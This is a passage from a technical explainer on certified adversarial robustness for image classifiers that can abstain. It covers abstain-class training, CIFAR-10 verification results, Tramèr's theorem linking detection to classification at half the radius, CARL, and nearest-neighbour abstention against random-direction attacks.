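β-CROWN can optimise the same weights together with its slopes and split multipliers. On small CIFAR-10 networks, this certified 1 to 2 percentage points more images than intervals did.

### Training the network to use them

The training loss adds up three parts:

- the usual loss on the unperturbed image
- the worst loss for the correct label in the region, ignoring the option to abstain
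- the worst value in the region of a loss that is low if either the correct label or "abstain" scores well

The last part rewards abstaining on perturbed images, while the other two discourage the network from abstaining on everything. Interval bounds replace the exact worst cases, as in other certified training methods.

With several abstain classes, training can get stuck using only one, which Baharlouei and colleagues call "model degeneracy". In the one-dimensional example, both abstain classes can end up with a boundary near 5. Moving either boundary slightly doesn't reduce the error, so gradient descent doesn't move one of them to −5. On CIFAR-10, a small network performed best with four abstain classes, and worse with ten than with one.

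To prevent this, they add a penalty based on the weights in the bounds. The loss rises if an abstain class's average weight over a batch of images falls below a chosen minimum. Because the penalty links the weights of different images, the program must optimise those weights together, so they use batches of at most 64 images. With the penalty, results stayed about the same for any number of abstain classes from four up to twice the number of labels. They suggest using as many abstain classes as labels.

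### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracies calculated from the published error rates. For networks with abstain classes, "certified" means the verifier proved that the network returns either the correct label or "abstain" for every input in the region.

| Radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | interval training, no abstain class | 49.5% | 31.6% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP, no abstain class | 46.0% | 33.1% |
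| 8/255 | one abstain class | 44.4% | 36.4% |
| 8/255 | several, verified with intervals | 43.3% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | several, verified with β-CROWN | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| 16/255 | interval training, no abstain class | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| 16/255 | CROWN-IBP, no abstain class | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| 16/255 | one abstain class | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| 16/255 | several, verified with intervals | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| 16/255 | several, verified with β-CROWN | 33.8% | 37.2% |

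The gain from abstaining is larger at 16/255, where one abstain class raises the certified share by 9 to 10 points. At 8/255, much of the apparent gain comes from comparison with a weak baseline. Kaulen and colleagues later retuned interval training and reached a certified share of 35.4% at 8/255, under the stricter requirement and with 51.0% accuracy. The network with one abstain class certifies one point more, but its accuracy is 6.6 points lower.

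Using several abstain classes instead of one adds 2 to 3 points when both networks are verified with intervals. The β-CROWN result at 8/255 needs some caution because it left only 57.55% of the images uncertified, while in a separate test at the same radius, an attack succeeded on 60.29% of the images for a network with almost the same accuracy. A sound verifier can't certify an image on which an attack succeeds, so the two tests must have used different networks or counted errors differently.

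The later paper *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers* also combines abstention with randomized smoothing. Its system removes noise from each noisy copy of an image before classifying it, and can abstain on a copy if the classifier is uncertain. The smoothed system as a whole still returns a label and keeps its certificates. On CIFAR-10, this improves accuracy, especially on unaltered images.

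### Scoring well by abstaining too often

At 16/255, the networks with several abstain classes have more certified images than correctly classified ones. This is possible because an image counts as certified even if the network abstains on the unperturbed version. A network that always abstains would be certified on every image and have an accuracy of 0%.

The two figures also imply that the network abstains on at least 3.44% of the unaltered images. It classifies only 33.75% correctly, but 37.19% are certified, and it must be abstaining on any certified image that doesn't receive its correct label. The true abstention rate could be much higher, because the accuracy figure doesn't separate abstentions from wrong labels.

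Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, count an abstention on an unaltered input as an error and minimise

natural error + λ × adversarial error,

where λ now sets how much errors under attack matter. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, combines both conditions in one measure. An input counts as a success only if the network classifies the unaltered version correctly and returns the correct label or "abstain" for every perturbed version. Always abstaining then scores 0%.

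Even this measure allows the network to abstain after a tiny change. In an MNIST example from *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), a method called CCAT rejected only 1.82% of the unaltered images and scored 75.50% on a measure like Tramèr's under attacks of radius 0.4. But for 99.30% of the test images, some change of at most 0.02 made it abstain. An attacker could therefore send almost any image to the fallback with a barely visible change. To address this, the paper proposes adding a penalty for rejecting perturbed inputs.

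### Detection at one radius, classification at half of it

Tramèr proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, letting a classifier abstain on altered inputs instead of classifying them correctly increases the achievable robustness radius by only a factor of two.

Suppose a network with an abstain option succeeds on an input x at radius ε. We can build a classifier that never abstains and is correct for every change of up to ε/2:

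1. Run the network on the received input x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it abstains, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an input on which it doesn't abstain, and return the label it gives there. If there is none, guess.

The search always finds an input, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the network doesn't abstain on x. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct. In the threshold example with the abstain class, the network abstains at z = 0.5. Any input within 0.5 of that point on which the network doesn't abstain lies between 0 and 0.2, where the network gives label 2.

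The reverse construction starts with a classifier that is correct within ε/2 of x. The new system abstains if any input within ε/2 of the received one has a different label, like a GloRo network that checks at half the radius. By the same midpoint argument, it never returns a wrong label within ε of x. (The theorem claims to cover any measure of distance, but the proof needs midpoints to exist, as they do for the usual distances between images.)

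A verifier can replace the exact check by rejecting every input that it can't certify at ε/2. The system's ordinary accuracy then falls to the classifier's certified accuracy at that radius.

Limits on classifiers therefore also apply to detectors. If every classifier has an error rate of at least β at radius ε, every detector has an error rate of at least β at 2ε. (The paper gives the detector's radius as ε/2, which doesn't follow from the proof.)

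Tramèr uses the result to check claims about 14 published detectors, none of them certified. For 12 of them, the claimed performance would imply a classifier far more robust than the best one known. For example, the claimed robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% at a Euclidean radius of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at radius 1.45, where the best known classifier achieved 30%. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

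The implied classifiers are impractical, because searching for an accepted input is itself a hard problem. Tramèr argues that a breakthrough would still be surprising, since the amount of training data seems to limit robustness more than computing time does. The argument is weaker for certified accuracy, which more computation clearly can improve. Even so, the certified results were close to the prediction:

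| Detector radius | Certified with an abstain class | Certified classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

If the figures for the abstain class include images on which the network always abstains, they are too high for this comparison. The ordinary classifier with a live check would then be further ahead, but it would require running a verifier on every input.

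### Abstaining near the boundary

Laidlaw and Feizi also study a classifier that abstains on any input within a distance γ of its decision boundary. They describe its errors using signed margins. An input's signed margin is its distance to the boundary, with a minus sign if the classifier gets the input wrong. If F(s) is the share of inputs with a signed margin below s, then

natural error = F(γ) and adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ).

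The second formula holds because a perturbed input must lie more than γ inside the wrong area to avoid abstention. The original input must then be within ε − γ of the boundary or already misclassified. At γ = ε/2, both expressions equal F(ε/2), the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong at half the radius, which agrees with Tramèr's result. Increasing γ to ε lowers the bound on the adversarial error to F(0), the classifier's ordinary error rate, but raises the natural error to F(ε).

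Finding the exact distance to the boundary is too slow for a large network, so the paper's program attacks each input it receives and abstains if the attack changes the input's label. Because the attack can miss a closer boundary, the formulas don't give a guarantee for this program.

Their alternative, CARL, jointly trains the network to classify inputs and to abstain. One of its losses for perturbed inputs is −log(p_y + pₐ), where p_y and pₐ are the probabilities of the correct label and "abstain". If these are 0.10 and 0.85, the loss is only about 0.05, compared with 2.3 for the usual loss, −log(p_y). During training, attacks search for inputs that the network misclassifies without abstaining.

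CARL had lower natural and adversarial errors than the boundary rule on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, possibly because the network can abstain between nearby inputs with different labels, so the boundary no longer has to wind between them. CARL also usually abstained on pure noise. Laidlaw and Feizi tested it with six attacks designed to avoid abstentions, a stronger test than many detectors had faced, but they did not certify its robustness.

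### When abstaining makes a large difference

Abstaining can help far more against an attacker who can move a network's features any distance, but only along randomly chosen directions. The features are the numbers that enter the network's last layer, and a small change to an image can move them a long way. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies this attacker.

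A classifier that must always answer can't withstand an attacker who moves feature vectors far in a random direction. In a large enough ball around the data, at least one class fills no more than half of the volume. For nearly every input in that class, a large enough move lands in another class with a probability of almost one half or more, however well separated the classes are.

With abstention, a simple rule works. It returns the label of the nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and otherwise "don't know". To cause an error, the attacker's line has to pass within τ of a training example from another class. If the nearest such example is at distance r, and τ is much smaller than r, the probability of this is at most

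m(cτ / (r√(1 − n₃/n₂)))^(n₂ − n₃),

where m is the number of training examples, n₂ the number of features, n₃ the number of random directions and c a constant. With 50,000 examples, 512 features, one direction and cτ/r = 0.5, this is below 10⁻¹⁴⁸. The rule also rarely abstains on unaltered inputs if the training examples cover each class densely enough.

Real features are less tidy. Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with 512 features and one random direction, computing the strongest attack exactly. In some tests, they first removed training examples that were within τ of an example from another class. The table gives results for features trained with labels:

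| Rule | Wrong, unaltered | Wrong under attack | Abstains, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 5.6% | 100% | never |
| τ = 3, all examples | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| τ = 2, all examples | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| τ = 3, close examples removed | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| τ = 2, close examples removed | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Removing close examples matters more than the choice of τ. For features trained without labels, the rule reduced errors under attack to 1.2%, but it abstained on a third of the unaltered images.

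These results don't contradict Tramèr's theorem, which limits how far an attacker can move an input but lets the attacker choose any direction. The results here assume an unlimited distance and a random direction. To search for an accepted input that could have produced the altered features, a classifier would have to consider every direction, and could then find training examples from any class. The random-direction assumption may suit changes such as brightness or rotation, but an attacker who can choose each pixel can look for directions that lead to another class.
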